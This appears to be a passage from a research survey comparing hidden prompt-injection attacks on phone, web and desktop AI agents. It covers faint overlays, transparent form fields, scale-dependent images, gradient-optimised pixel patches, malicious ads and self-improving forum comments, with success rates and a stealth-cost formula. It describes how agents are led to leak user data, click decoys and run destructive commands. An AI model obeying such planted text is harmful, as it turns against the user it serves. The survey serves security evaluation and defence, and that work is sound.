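C = 1 − Aₕ / Aᵥ.

Suppose users stop a share s of the visible attacks and none of the hidden ones. The attacker then does harm at rate Aᵥ(1 − s) with visible text and Aₕ with hidden text, so hiding the text helps the attacker only if C is smaller than s.

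### Faint text on a phone screen

Zhang and colleagues used faint overlay text to attack phone agents that run on the user's computer and control the phone through a debugging connection. The attacker needs a malicious app on the phone with permission to draw over other apps. The app covers the screen with a see-through layer that displays the text and lets touches pass, so the phone seems to work normally.

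To find out how faint the text could be, the researchers displayed a harmless phrase and counted how often each model read it in 20 attempts:

| Text opacity | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GLM-4V | Qwen3-VL-Plus | AutoGLM-Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 each | 19 | 18 |
| 5% | 20 each | 20 | 19 |
| 8%, 10% and 20% | 20 each | 20 | 20 |

By this measure, all five agent frameworks in the study failed: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. But the table only records whether an agent read the text, and an agent can read an instruction without obeying it. Zhang and colleagues treat the wording that would persuade an agent as a separate problem. They give one demonstration in which AppAgent acted on faint text. The text, disguised as a system notice, made the agent wait, which gave the malicious app time to tamper with the next screenshot. The agent then ran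 a harmless command on the user's computer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the full attack works.

Their claim that people can't see such text rests on a 1968 experiment with striped patterns, and they didn't show their own overlays to anyone.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents would tap a decoy button in altered phone apps. Their attacker publishes an app that already contains the button and misleading text, without knowing what users will ask agents to do. For agents that look at the screen, the attacker puts the text at the top in a colour close to the background. The study counted an attack on a task as successful if the agent tapped the decoy within five steps in at least two of three runs.

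The average success rate was 67 per cent over 546 tasks in 13 apps. That average is weak evidence about faint text, because three of the five agents never received a screenshot and were instead attacked through text descriptions of the interface.

| What the agent received | Agents | Success rate across models and kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots only | AppAgent | 56–84% |
| Screenshots and text descriptions | M3A | 75–99% |
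| Text descriptions only | DroidBot-GPT, AutoDroid, T3A | 33–98% |

AppAgent's row is the best evidence so far that agents will act on text that people rarely notice unprompted. But it doesn't give a value for C, because Li and colleagues used only one level of contrast and never ran the same attack with plainly visible text.

They do provide a hint that the faint text was near the limit of what the agents could read. Before building the altered apps, they had edited the attack straight into the screenshots or text descriptions that the agents received, and the average success rate was about ten percentage points higher than in the apps. Where the rate fell for agents that use screenshots, 64 per cent of cases were due to the agent failing to recognise the planted content because its contrast, size or surroundings had changed slightly.

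In Brave's 2025 disclosure about the Comet browser, the attacker needed only a web page, not an app on the victim's phone, to get faint text into the screenshot.

### Parts of the screenshot that the user never sees

A phone's screenshot is a complete rectangle, so it includes the pixels behind the front camera and beyond the display's rounded corners, which are partly or completely hidden from the user. Text there doesn't have to be faint, since the phone's hardware hides it.

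Zhang and colleagues put a short command in the rounded corners, and all five agents recognised it. Li and colleagues placed their decoy button behind the camera, with the faint text on either side. When they varied the size, shape and position of the camera cutout, again by editing screenshots, the attack's success rate ranged from 65 to 85 per cent. Moving the cutout from the centre to the left lowered the rate from 83 to 68 per cent for M3A and from 79 to 65 per cent for AppAgent.

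Hiding text this way limits the attacker to a few words and a layout that suits the phone model. The camera trick also needs an app that can fill the whole display. Hiding the text also depends on the user looking at the phone itself, since someone watching its screen mirrored on a computer would probably see the corners too.

An attacker can keep text off the display by adding it to the screenshot after the phone has taken it. Four of the five agents save each screenshot to shared storage before the computer collects it, and an app with access to that storage can change the image first. Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 attempts against each of those four. MobA sends the image directly to the computer, so the malicious app had no file to change.

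Nobody watching the phone could see this text, even if it were large and black. The researchers made it faint anyway, because some agents keep their screenshots and a user might look through them later. They also tried text that differs from its background in colour but not in brightness, which people find harder to see. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4V and Qwen3-VL-Plus read it every time with colour changes of one to three steps out of 255. AutoGLM, a much smaller model, needed 11 to 15 steps.

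When an attack tampers with the screenshot, the evaluator has to decide whether the user would have seen the phone's screen or the agent's saved images. Any added text passes a perceptibility test if participants watch the phone, but a large black sentence fails if they look at the saved images.

### Text in the page code

In the Environmental Injection Attack, the text can be completely transparent. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) added a form field to a web page and a sentence that told the agent to type the user's details there. A script sent off whatever the agent typed and then deleted the field, so the agent carried on with its task. The attacker must be able to change the website's code, either as a dishonest developer or by corrupting a software library that an honest developer uses. The hotel owner can only fill in a listing and doesn't have that access.

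A parameter α sets the opacity of the planted element and defaults to zero. At zero, the text does not appear in the screenshot at all, so the attack works only on agents that also read the page code.

SeeAct, the agent in these tests, first decides from the screenshot what to do next, such as typing the guest's name into the name field. It reads the code only after that, so transparent text can't influence the decision, but it can send the agent to the wrong field.

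Liao and colleagues tested this on 177 steps in which an agent had to enter personal information. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the planted field and typed what the attacker wanted. How much the transparency mattered depended on the attacker's aim:

- **A single detail, such as a name or phone number.** The fully transparent attack succeeded in up to 70 per cent of steps when GPT-4V ran the agent. Averaged over all positions on the page, it succeeded in 38 to 45 per cent of steps, depending on how the researchers built the field. Two weaker models had averages of 18 to 35 per cent and 5 to 11 per cent.
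- **The user's whole request, with dates, places and contact details.** The fully transparent attack never succeeded. The agent sometimes picked the planted field, but it typed only the name or number, because it had settled on that after looking at a clean screenshot. At 20 per cent opacity, which also put the text into the screenshot, the attack succeeded in up to 16 per cent of steps with GPT-4V and still never with the other two models.

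Someone who controls a website's code can steal a phone number without an AI agent, since an ordinary malicious script can copy whatever anyone types into a form. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that older attacks can't steal the user's whole request to the agent, because nobody types it into the page. Stealing that request requires an agent, and it is also the theft for which the attacker's text had to be slightly visible.

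An attacker can also hide text at the bottom of a page, where a user who doesn't scroll won't see it. Liao and colleagues suggest this for the slightly visible version of their attack. With the transparent version, moving the field to the very bottom reduced the success rate against GPT-4V to between 4 and 18 per cent.

The space that transparent elements take up can also reveal them. The researchers' automatic method left an odd white gap above one page's name field. They then adjusted five pages until each looked almost identical to the original, and the attack succeeded on four of them. Only the researchers judged how similar the pages looked. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

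Li and colleagues used the same approach against phone agents that read text descriptions of the interface. They added buttons too small for most people to notice, gave them misleading labels, and put false warnings into the descriptions of real buttons. Shrinking a button doesn't make its label harder for such an agent to read, so this kind of stealth barely weakens the attack.

More reasoning by the model didn't protect the agent either. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite running AutoDroid, one of the agents that read only text, the attack's success rate on tasks the app supported rose from 43 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting to 79 per cent at the highest. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to treat the planted text as evidence.

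### Small type and matching colours

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, varied the size and colour of text more systematically, but they tested a model on images rather than agents at work. They printed instructions on photographs and sent each one to GPT-4-turbo with no user request. The attack succeeded if the model ignored the photo and produced the attacker's chosen output. With neon purple text in the middle of the picture, 12 wordings had success rates between 73 and 100 per cent.

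The researchers then took the eight best wordings and made the type smaller:

| Type size, relative to the largest in this comparison | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38% |
| 83% | 27% |
| 67% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 33% | 0% |

These eight wordings had all succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time in the first test, where the type started at more than three times the largest size in the table and shrank only if it didn't fit. The letters stayed bright purple throughout. A person might well notice a purple smudge on a photograph of a beach without being able to read it, so at the smallest sizes the attack could fail against the model and still alert the user.

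Colour gave more varied results. The researchers compared three ways of making letters resemble the photo behind them:

| How the letters got their colour | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Each pixel of a letter is a slightly altered version of the photo pixel behind it | 10% |
| Each letter takes the average colour of the patch behind it, slightly altered | 19%, or 25% with the text spread over several areas |
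| All letters share one colour, close to the average of the whole area | 41%, or 64% with an addition to the wording |

The 10 per cent figure applies only to the first method, in which the photo's texture continues through the letters and breaks up their outlines. Letters in a single colour keep their outlines, and the model could read them much more often. Success still depended on contrast. With the best wording, the success rate was 18 per cent when the letters exactly matched the average colour of the area, and it rose to 52 and then 64 per cent as they became brighter.

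Adding a mention of the objects in the photo to the instruction raised the success rate from 41 to 64 per cent without changing the text's colour. An attacker can therefore recover some of the success lost to stealth by writing a more persuasive instruction. An evaluator who tests hidden text with only one wording could overestimate C.

Nagaraja and colleagues describe the text as nearly invisible but didn't test it on people. It's also hard to say how their rates would carry over to agents. GPT-4-turbo had no user task competing with the planted instruction, which probably made it more likely to follow that instruction than an agent would be. But web pages have large plain areas where faint letters are easier to read than on a photograph, and newer models read faint text better.

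### Text that appears when the image shrinks

Shrinking an image usually destroys small text, but it can also reveal hidden text. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures of busy textures, such as woven fabric or dense leaves, in which broad areas of light and dark form letters. At full size, the fine texture hides the letters. Shrinking the picture averages neighbouring pixels, which smooths out the texture but leaves the broad areas, so a model can read the words. The attacker needs to control only an image, so the hotel owner could try this with a photo of a patterned carpet.

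The researchers showed 300 such pictures, each 512 by 512 pixels, to four commercial models. An attack counted as successful if the model reported the instruction when shown a smaller copy of the picture but not when shown the full-size one.

| Size of the smaller copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 58.8% |
| 128 × 128 pixels | 17.7% |
| 224 × 224 pixels | 6.9% |
| 336 × 336 pixels | 5.6% |

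Some of this decline follows from the definition of success. A model that can read the text at 336 pixels can probably read it at 512 as well, and then the picture doesn't count as a success. If the "smaller" copy were also 512 pixels, the rate would be zero for any picture. The table therefore shows how often two versions of a picture lead a model to different answers, not how often the model can read the text.

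The evidence that the text goes unnoticed at full size also comes from tests on models, not people, and Zhao and colleagues are careful not to claim that people can't see it. Someone who steps back from the screen or sees the picture as a thumbnail also loses the fine texture, and might then read the words.

The researchers then put the pictures on web pages and tested two agents on them, one running on Gemini-3-Flash and the other on GPT-4o. The Gemini-3-Flash agent reported the hidden instruction in 68 per cent of cases (baseline 37) and the GPT-4o agent in 30 per cent (baseline 13). They rarely acted on it. Gemini-3-Flash took a relevant action in 4.0 per cent of cases (baseline 2.3) and GPT-4o in 3.7 per cent (baseline 1.7). If each agent saw all 300 pictures, that is 12 cases against a baseline of 7 for Gemini-3-Flash and 11 against 5 for GPT-4o, and differences this small could be due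 to chance.

This gap between reading and acting is a good reason not to treat the near-perfect reading rates for faint overlays as attack success rates. The gap was narrower for AppAgent, which tapped the decoy in most tasks. But the text in that app said the agent had to press the button before continuing, whereas the textured pictures were only displayed on the page.

Blurring or compressing the pictures first made no real difference. In a separate test with another model, the attack's success rate was 68 per cent without these measures and 67 to 69 per cent with them. A detector that compares several sizes of a picture and rejects it if text shows up only in the reduced copies worked better. It cut the success rate from 61 to 24 per cent and rejected none of 70 harmless pictures. When the researchers let the attack adapt to the detector for one round, the detector still cut the success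 rate from 43 to 15 per cent.

### Why the cost depends on what reaches the model

Where a study includes both an easier-to-see and a harder-to-see version, it's possible to estimate C:

| Change that makes the text harder to see | Success before | Success after | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay opacity from 20% to 2%, reading only (Zhang and colleagues) | 100% | 90–100% | 0–10% |
| Bright purple to one colour near the background, same basic wording (Nagaraja and colleagues) | 100% | 41% | 59% |
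| Bright purple to pixel-by-pixel blending (Nagaraja and colleagues) | 100% | At most 10% | At least 90% |
| Purple type reduced to a third of its size (Nagaraja and colleagues) | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| Opacity from 20% to zero, theft of the whole request (Liao and colleagues) | Up to 16% | 0% | 100% |

These figures are rough. The first row would probably be worse for the attacker if it counted how often agents obeyed, and the rows about purple text also reflect differences in size and position. Still, the range is so wide that no single estimate of how much stealth reduces an attack's success could be right for every agent.

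Much of the difference comes from how the agent reads the page. An agent that reads page code receives transparent text in full, so transparency doesn't weaken the attack at that stage, while an agent that works only from screenshots receives none of the text. If a product switched from page code to screenshots, C could rise from about zero to 100 per cent without any change to the attack or the page.

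Resizing matters just as much for text in a screenshot. The breakfast line in black at 3 per cent opacity is 8 steps darker than the white page. If the agent shrinks each side of the screenshot to a third, each new pixel averages a three-by-three block of old ones. An upright stroke one pixel wide then fills only a third of a new pixel, so the difference falls to fewer than 3 steps, while a stroke six pixels wide can keep all 8. Faint text is therefore easier to lose when it is also small, and a line that a model reads at full size may vanish when the agent shrinks the screenshot. Li and colleagues found that small models such as Gemma 4 E4B often ignored their faint text, and they suspect that heavier shrinking or compression is the cause.

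The textured pictures, by contrast, work best when the agent shrinks the image to an eighth of its width. Anthropic's sample code shrinks screenshots only slightly, so those pictures would probably do little against an agent that follows it, while most faint text would stay readable. To measure how much hiding weakens an attack, an evaluator therefore has to save the exact image that the model received and run a visible version of the same attack for comparison.

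Whether hiding the text helps the attacker depends on how often users would stop a visible attack. If they would stop at most one in ten, hiding helps only when the method barely reduces the attack's success, as with faint overlays on capable models or transparent text for an agent that reads code. If they would stop seven in ten, hiding helps even with the 59 per cent loss from a text colour near the background.

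The ways of hiding text that weaken an attack least also tend to need the most access. Faint overlays, hidden corners and altered screenshots require a malicious app on the victim's phone, and transparent form fields require control of a website's code. An attacker who can only write a hotel listing may not even be able to choose the colour of the text. A test that counts only hidden attacks will therefore tend to leave out the attackers with the least access, although Brave's web page shows there are exceptions.

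## Hiding instructions in small pixel changes, and what it costs the attack

Faint or tiny text still has to be legible to the model. An attacker can avoid this requirement by changing a picture's pixels in a pattern that contains no words but makes the model more likely to take a particular action. The attacker usually needs the model's weights to find such a pattern.

### Searching for the pattern

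A model writes its next action as text, such as a click at a pair of coordinates. Anyone with the weights can calculate how likely the model is to write a given action when it sees a given screenshot. The gradients then show which way to move each colour value to make that action more likely. The search repeats three steps:

1. A program calculates the gradients for the current picture.
2. It moves the colour values slightly in the direction that makes the wanted action more likely.
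3. It pulls back any value that has moved further than a fixed limit allows.

Stated as an optimisation problem, the attacker looks for the change δ that

maximises P(a* | p, h, x + δ)

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and δᵢ = 0 for every i outside R.

Here x is the clean screenshot, a* is the action the attacker wants, p is the prompt and h is the history of earlier steps. P is the probability that the model assigns to a*. δᵢ is the change to a single colour value, ε is the largest change allowed, and R is the part of the screen that the attacker controls. Attackers rarely know the user's request, so they usually search for one δ that works across many invented requests and screens.

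A rough calculation shows why tiny changes can be enough. If gᵢ is the gradient for colour value i, a small change raises the logarithm of the probability by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. The attacker gains most by moving every value the full distance ε in whichever direction helps, which gives

gain ≈ ε × Σ |gᵢ|, summed over R.

A picture of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, so many very small effects can add up to a large one. Doubling ε doubles the gain, and so does doubling the area if the extra pixels matter as much as the others. This approximation breaks down for larger changes. But any change allowed at 8 steps out of 255 is also allowed at 16, so loosening the limit can never lower the best achievable probability, though it makes the attacker's changes easier to see.

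### A wallpaper and a social media post

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) used this method against agents that operate a Windows desktop. They put one altered picture, which they call a malicious image patch, in the middle of a desktop wallpaper and another in a post on the social network Bluesky. Each covered about a seventh of the screen. An earlier version of the paper gives the limit on pixel changes as 25 steps out of 255, with the changes fading towards the corners of the wallpaper patch.

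The patches had to make the agent write a short program that either overloaded the computer's memory or opened a pornographic website. An attack succeeded only if the agent wrote the whole program exactly. The shorter program was 33 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and the longer one 52. The search continued until each token had a probability of at least 99 per cent given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole program was therefore at least 0.99³³ ≈ 72 per cent for the shorter one and 0.99⁵² ≈ 59 per cent for the longer one.

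The agents ran on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta. A patch made for one request and one screen always worked on that pair. With new requests on the same screen it worked 31 to 100 per cent of the time, but it never worked on a different screen. Aichberger and colleagues then made patches for 12 requests and 12 screens at once, which helped a great deal:

| What was new to the patch | Model always picks the likeliest token | Model picks tokens with more randomness |
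|---|---|---|
| Requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| Requests, screens and the software that labels buttons for the model | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| Request and screens, after the agent had found its own way to Bluesky | 42–67% | 38–45% |

The new screens had different icons or posts around the patch, but no icon covered the wallpaper patch, and the altered post always came first in the feed.

One patch made for three versions of Llama 3.2 worked at least 92 per cent of the time on each. It failed on a fourth version not included in the search, although it made that model slightly more likely to write the program. An attacker therefore has to know, or guess, which model will process the picture. Aichberger and colleagues argue that with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. This is a fair point about total harm, but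 it doesn't make the attack likely to work on any given agent.

### A whole page and the monitor that displays it

In *WebInject*, Wang, Bloch and colleagues assume a more powerful attacker, who can change a web page's source code, such as a dishonest administrator or somebody who has broken into the site. The attacker alters pixels across the whole page by up to 16 steps. Whether users could see this change is disputed.

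The difficulty is that the monitor's colour profile and the agent's resizing both alter the pixels before the model receives them. In the optimisation problem, x + δ becomes

r(M(I + δ)),

where I is the page's raw pixels, M is the colour conversion for one type of monitor and r is the resizing. Neither M nor r supplies the gradients that the search needs. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each monitor's colour conversion and replaced the resizing with a version that has gradients. A script in the page then applies the finished change whenever a browser displays the page.

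The tests covered 212 real pages and 500 synthetic ones on five open models (UI-TARS, Phi-4, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3). The attack counted as successful if the model wrote exactly the action the attacker wanted, normally a click at a randomly chosen point. The average success rate was between 96 and 98 per cent for every model. Pop-ups with readable instructions succeeded between 3 and 35 per cent of the time. Searching for the pixel changes on the screenshot and then putting them into the page, without allowing for the monitor's effect on them, gave a success rate of 0 per cent on all five models.

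These high rates depend on the attacker preparing for a specific situation. The program searched for a separate change for each combination of page, request and target action. Success rates fell only slightly when the request was reworded (for example, from 99 to 96 per cent for Gemma 3 on one set of pages) or when one change had to suit several monitors. But Wang and colleagues made up the agent's earlier steps at random and counted only the next action the model wrote, so they did not measure what the click would have done.

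### One picture on somebody else's site

A hotel owner can't edit a booking site's code but can upload a room photo. *MIRAGE* tests an attacker in this position, such as a merchant or an advertiser who controls one region of a trusted page. The attack first uses an image generator to redraw the picture so that it steers the model but still looks like a normal product picture. A search then adds noise of up to 16 steps to the darkest 30 per cent of the pixels, where people are less likely to notice it.

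The researchers pasted the altered pictures into stored screenshots for 163 tasks from 137 websites. Because SeeAct, the main agent in the study, decides on an action before it picks the button or link, the paper reports success at both stages. The table gives the range across four open models:

| Attack | Agent describes the wanted action | Agent also picks the right element |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 95–98% | 70–97% |
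| WebInject, as rebuilt by the MIRAGE researchers | 34–82% | 17–75% |
| Readable instructions in the same region, two wordings | 16–36% | 4–27% |
| Pop-up | 15–29% | 4–10% |

The rebuilt WebInject did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' own tests. The code, the tasks and the definition of success all differed, so the gap is weak evidence about which attack is better.

The hidden attack did several times better than readable instructions, although hiding text usually makes an attack weaker. With LLaVA, one of the four models, MIRAGE succeeded 96 per cent of the time at the first stage, compared with 17 per cent for the better of the two visible wordings. The formula for the share of success lost by hiding gives C = 1 − 95.7/17.2 ≈ −4.6. This value is negative because the hidden attack used the model's gradients and the visible text did not, so it makes little sense as a measure of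 the success lost by hiding.

A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same access, and one of the paper's other tests comes close. When the noise could go anywhere in the picture instead of only in dark areas, the success rate on LLaVA rose from 95.7 to 97.4 per cent. The LPIPS score, which is higher when the altered picture looks less like the original, rose from 0.068 to 0.106. For an attacker who already has the weights, keeping the noise in dark areas therefore makes the altered picture look more like the original and lowers the success rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

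The attacker also pays in computing time. MIRAGE needed about an hour for each attack, while preparing a pop-up took about a second.

### From target text to actual damage

Stored screenshots can show what a model would write, but not whether the agent could carry it out. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put altered pictures on live web pages and let agents work. They made a project page on GitHub Pages and a copy of CSDN, a Chinese site for developers, each with a 700-by-500-pixel picture in a fixed position. The limit on pixel changes was about 32 steps out of 255, twice WebInject's default.

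While the agent did a harmless task, the picture was supposed to make it run a damaging command, for example to copy a private key, delete a folder or stop a service. Liu and colleagues combined 15 such goals with 2 pages and 4 harmless tasks, which gave 120 cases for each of five models and 600 in all. They measured success at three points:

- **Text.** The model writes the complete target text in an offline test.
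- **Action.** In a live run, the agent's software recognises the model's output as the target action.
- **Effect.** A check of the computer afterwards finds the change that the attacker wanted.

| Model | Text | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
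| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS looks like the most vulnerable model in the offline test, where it wrote the target text every time. It looks like the safest in live runs, but there it misclicked or repeated steps, and the attack never took effect. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 attacks that succeeded in live runs. Across the other four models, the final success rate is only 11.5 per cent.

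The fall from 84.5 to 47 per cent has at least two causes. Some models produced explanations or broken fragments where the software expected a command. Liu and colleagues also report that when the picture reached the model through a real browser, rendering, cropping, compression and small layout changes disturbed the pattern. The higher figure comes from offline tests and the lower one from live runs, so they don't show how much each cause contributed. Even after the software had recognised the action, some attacks failed because the wrong window had focus, steps came in the wrong order or the agent lacked permission.

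The success rates from the other three works do not go as far as this last measure. Aichberger and colleagues counted exact program text, Wang and colleagues counted exact action text, and MIRAGE's second measure counted the correct action and element. Their rates of 90 per cent or more therefore do not show that the earlier attacks were stronger than AgentHijack, whose rate was 20 per cent.

Even the 20 per cent may be too high for a typical user. All four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, so it was partway to running a command before the attack began. In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, ran the attacker's command and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A watching user would have expected a terminal and might have missed one extra command. A terminal that opened during a hotel booking would be much harder to miss, however well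 the attacker had hidden the changes to the picture.

### What a looser pixel limit buys

Of the four groups behind these attacks, only Wang and colleagues report results from changing the limit alone. As they raised it from 4 to 32 steps, the average success rate across their five models rose to nearly 100 per cent, but it had already reached about 97 per cent at 16 steps. An attacker who has the model's weights and can alter a whole page therefore has little reason to make the changes more visible than the 16-step limit allows.

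The figures from different papers don't form a similar curve. AgentHijack had the loosest limit and the lowest final rate, but it also had the strictest definition of success. The attack in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) steers computer-use agents with a limit of only 8 steps, but it aims to influence which option the agent prefers, which may be easier than making it write an exact command.

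A tight limit may also become harder to keep as models improve. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites earlier findings that when pictures still fool models that resist such attacks, they tend to contain visible features of whatever the attacker wants the model to see. A person might then notice that something is wrong.

### What the attack needs besides pixels

In all four works, the attacker had the target model's weights. A pixel attack can therefore affect only some of the agents that visit a page, while readable text can influence any agent that reads it.

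Let q be the share of visiting agents that run a model for which the attacker has prepared the picture. If the pixel attack succeeds at rate Aₚ on those models and nowhere else, its rate over all visitors is q × Aₚ. Suppose visible text succeeds at rate Aᵥ on every model and users stop a share s of those attacks. The pixel attack does more harm only if

q > Aᵥ(1 − s) / Aₚ.

At *MIRAGE*'s first-stage rates for SeeAct, with nobody watching, the attacker would need to predict the model correctly in at least 18 to 37 per cent of visits, depending on the model. If users stopped half of the visible attacks and none of the hidden ones, 9 to 18 per cent would be enough. These figures are only illustrative, because text doesn't work equally well on every model. But they show that an attacker who can't predict the model may do better with visible text, even when some users are watching.

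The picture also has to survive whatever happens to it before it reaches the model. The evidence on this varies by attack:

- **Resizing.** Both Aichberger and colleagues and Wang and colleagues built resizing into their search, and their attacks survived it. An attacker has to anticipate roughly how the agent will resize the screenshot.
- **Compression.** JPEG compression reduced the success rate in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* to 22.6 per cent. When the search allowed for compression in advance, the rate after compression was 41.3 per cent. By contrast, *Attention Hijacking* (2026) reports that its pictures withstand noise, compression, rotation and cropping on the model they were made for. Compressing every screenshot is therefore an uncertain defence, and heavy compression can also stop an agent from reading small type.
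- **Position.** In AgentHijack, the picture produced the target text in 11 of 12 offline trials at its original position and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions nearby. A booking site's banner or a different window size could move a hotel photo by more than that. Aichberger and colleagues' patches coped with changes around them, but those tests kept the wallpaper patch in the centre and the altered post at the top of the feed.
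- **Different screens.** Wang and colleagues' 0 per cent result suggests that ignoring the monitor's colour profile ruins an attack. Yet the AgentHijack pictures had some success on live pages, although their search did not model any monitor. Those agents ran in virtual machines, which may not apply a physical monitor's colour profile. If so, cloud agents on virtual displays could be easier targets in this respect than agents on a user's own computer.

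The four works also differ in the access they require. WebInject needs control of a page's code. MIRAGE and AgentHijack each need one picture, but AgentHijack's must be in exactly the right place. A wallpaper patch works only if the user installs the wallpaper, while the Bluesky version needs only an account and a place near the top of the feed. A hotel owner could meet MIRAGE's access requirements, except for having the model's weights.

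### Transfer to closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of the models behind their main commercial agents, so an attacker would have to prepare a picture on open models and hope it also succeeds against a closed one. None of the four works shows such an attack succeeding. Wang and colleagues did not test closed models because they lacked the computing power to search over several open models at once, and *MIRAGE* lists its need for gradients as a limitation.

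Newer evidence suggests that whether an attack transfers to other models depends on what it has to make them do. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes an attack with success rates of 92 to 100 per cent against two agents on shopping sites. Related models, such as upgraded or fine-tuned versions of the one attacked, also became more likely to write the attacker's command. In models with a different architecture, the image shifted confidence but didn't give the attacker reliable control. *Attention Hijacking* also calls transfer between models an open challenge for this kind of attack, and suggests that one reason is that models encode images and divide text into tokens differently.

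Attackers have had much more success making closed models misjudge what a picture shows. The pictures in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* came from a search on several public CLIP models, which match images with captions. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was shown a picture of a woman beside a copy that the search had altered to look more like a picture of a man to the CLIP models. It insisted that the two showed different people and cited their apparent genders.

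A second attack on closed models also withstood common changes to the picture. According to *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the attack succeeded on GPT-5 90 to 96 per cent of the time after JPEG compression, and 94 to 96 per cent after resizing. Averaging neighbouring pixels was the best defence tested, but the attack still succeeded on GPT-5 56 per cent of the time. These figures are for chat models that received the picture directly. In an agent's screenshot, the same picture might fill a tenth of the image, alongside text and buttons.

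The difference may arise because many models learn similar ideas of what a man or a hotel room looks like, while hiding an exact command depends on details of one model. If so, the hotel owner has little chance of using a photo to make a closed commercial agent tick the breakfast box, but might have a better chance of making a shabby room look luxurious to the agent, which could then recommend it. A watching user would see nothing odd in the agent's behaviour, though someone who looked at the photo might wonder about the recommendation.

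Products built on open models are more exposed because an attacker can download the base model. The results for models in the same lineage suggest that a company's own fine-tuning may not be enough to protect its product. MIRAGE uses open models partly because users can run them without paying for a commercial one.

Each of the four works tests part of the attack, but none tests all of it on a closed model. To do that, a researcher would upload a picture to a site that does its own compression, let a current commercial agent find it in a normal browser window, and check whether the attacker's action took effect. Until somebody runs this experiment, a low success rate for pixel attacks on a closed agent could mean that the model resists them or only that the attacker searched for the pixel changes on the wrong model.

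## Deciding which attacks count as realistic

Most of the hidden attacks described so far need a malicious app, control of a website's code or a model's weights. Someone with none of these can still write a forum comment or buy an advertisement. Whether an evaluation should include what that person can do depends on its rule about stealth. An evaluator could choose any of these:

- **No stealth required.** Any injected content counts, including a red banner across the page.
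- **Inconspicuous or plausible.** Content counts if a watching person would probably overlook it or take it for an ordinary part of the page.
- **Imperceptible.** Content counts only if a person who looks for it can't see it.

An attack that meets one of these rules also meets any looser rule, so choosing a rule means deciding how many attacks to exclude. Two attacks that use readable text, one in an advertisement and one in a forum comment, are examples of what a stricter rule could exclude.

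### A malicious advertisement

*AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who, like an advertiser, can supply only text, images and a link. The attacker has no access to the model and doesn't know what the user asked for, so the same ad has to work on every agent. The researchers based their ads on Google's display formats and used a mock server to insert them into pages. They tested agents on 72 VisualWebArena tasks and 43 OSWorld browser tasks, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the ad.

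The wording made an enormous difference. These results are for agents that received both a screenshot and the accessibility tree on VisualWebArena:

| Text of the ad | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coffee advertisement | 0% | 0% |
| Order to abandon all earlier instructions and click | 0% | 0% |
| Guess at the user's request | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Virus warning | 20.8% | 1.4% |
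| Click presented as a necessary step in the task | 93.5% | 66.7% |

The ad that most openly tried to take over the agent never worked, and the most successful one resembled a nuisance that people dismiss every day. An attacker who wanted clicks would therefore have had no reason to choose the more alarming ad.

The ad's size also mattered. With the successful wording and numbered tags on the page, GPT-4o clicked an ad covering 8 per cent of the screen in 94 per cent of tasks, and one covering 4 per cent in 38 per cent. By the earlier measure of how much stealth reduces an attack's success, halving the ad reduced it by about 60 per cent, even though the smaller ad was still in plain view. Warning the agent about advertisements in general left the success rate above 92 per cent. A warning in the user's request that named the exact button reduced the rate to 57 per cent.

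*AdInject* measures only whether the agent clicks the ad. In the tests, a click just closed the ad, and the researchers argue, without testing it, that doing damage after a click would be easy because the attacker controls the linked page. They also never submitted an ad to a real advertising network. They expect commercial interests to make screening lenient but concede that moderation could block the attack. Both *AdInject* and the pop-up study treat visibility to people as less important when nobody supervises the agent.

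### A forum comment that improves with practice

In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the attacker control a single forum comment. They randomly sampled 50 cases from *RedTeamCUA*, the benchmark by Liao and colleagues, in which an agent reads a forum thread during a task such as installing software. The attacker uses the comment to try to make the agent delete a file, stop a service, send out data or do some other harm on the user's computer.

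A language model writes the comment. If the attack fails, the model reads the record of the agent's run, identifies why it failed and adds a general lesson to a library that it can use when writing later comments, including those for other cases. A program then inspects the computer and counts the attack as successful only if the agent both did the harm and completed the user's task.

| Attack | Attempts per case | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
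|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's fixed comment | 1 | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| SIR without lessons from failures | Up to 10 | 34% | 10% | 8% |
| SIR with lessons from failures | Up to 10 | 54% | 24% | 28% |

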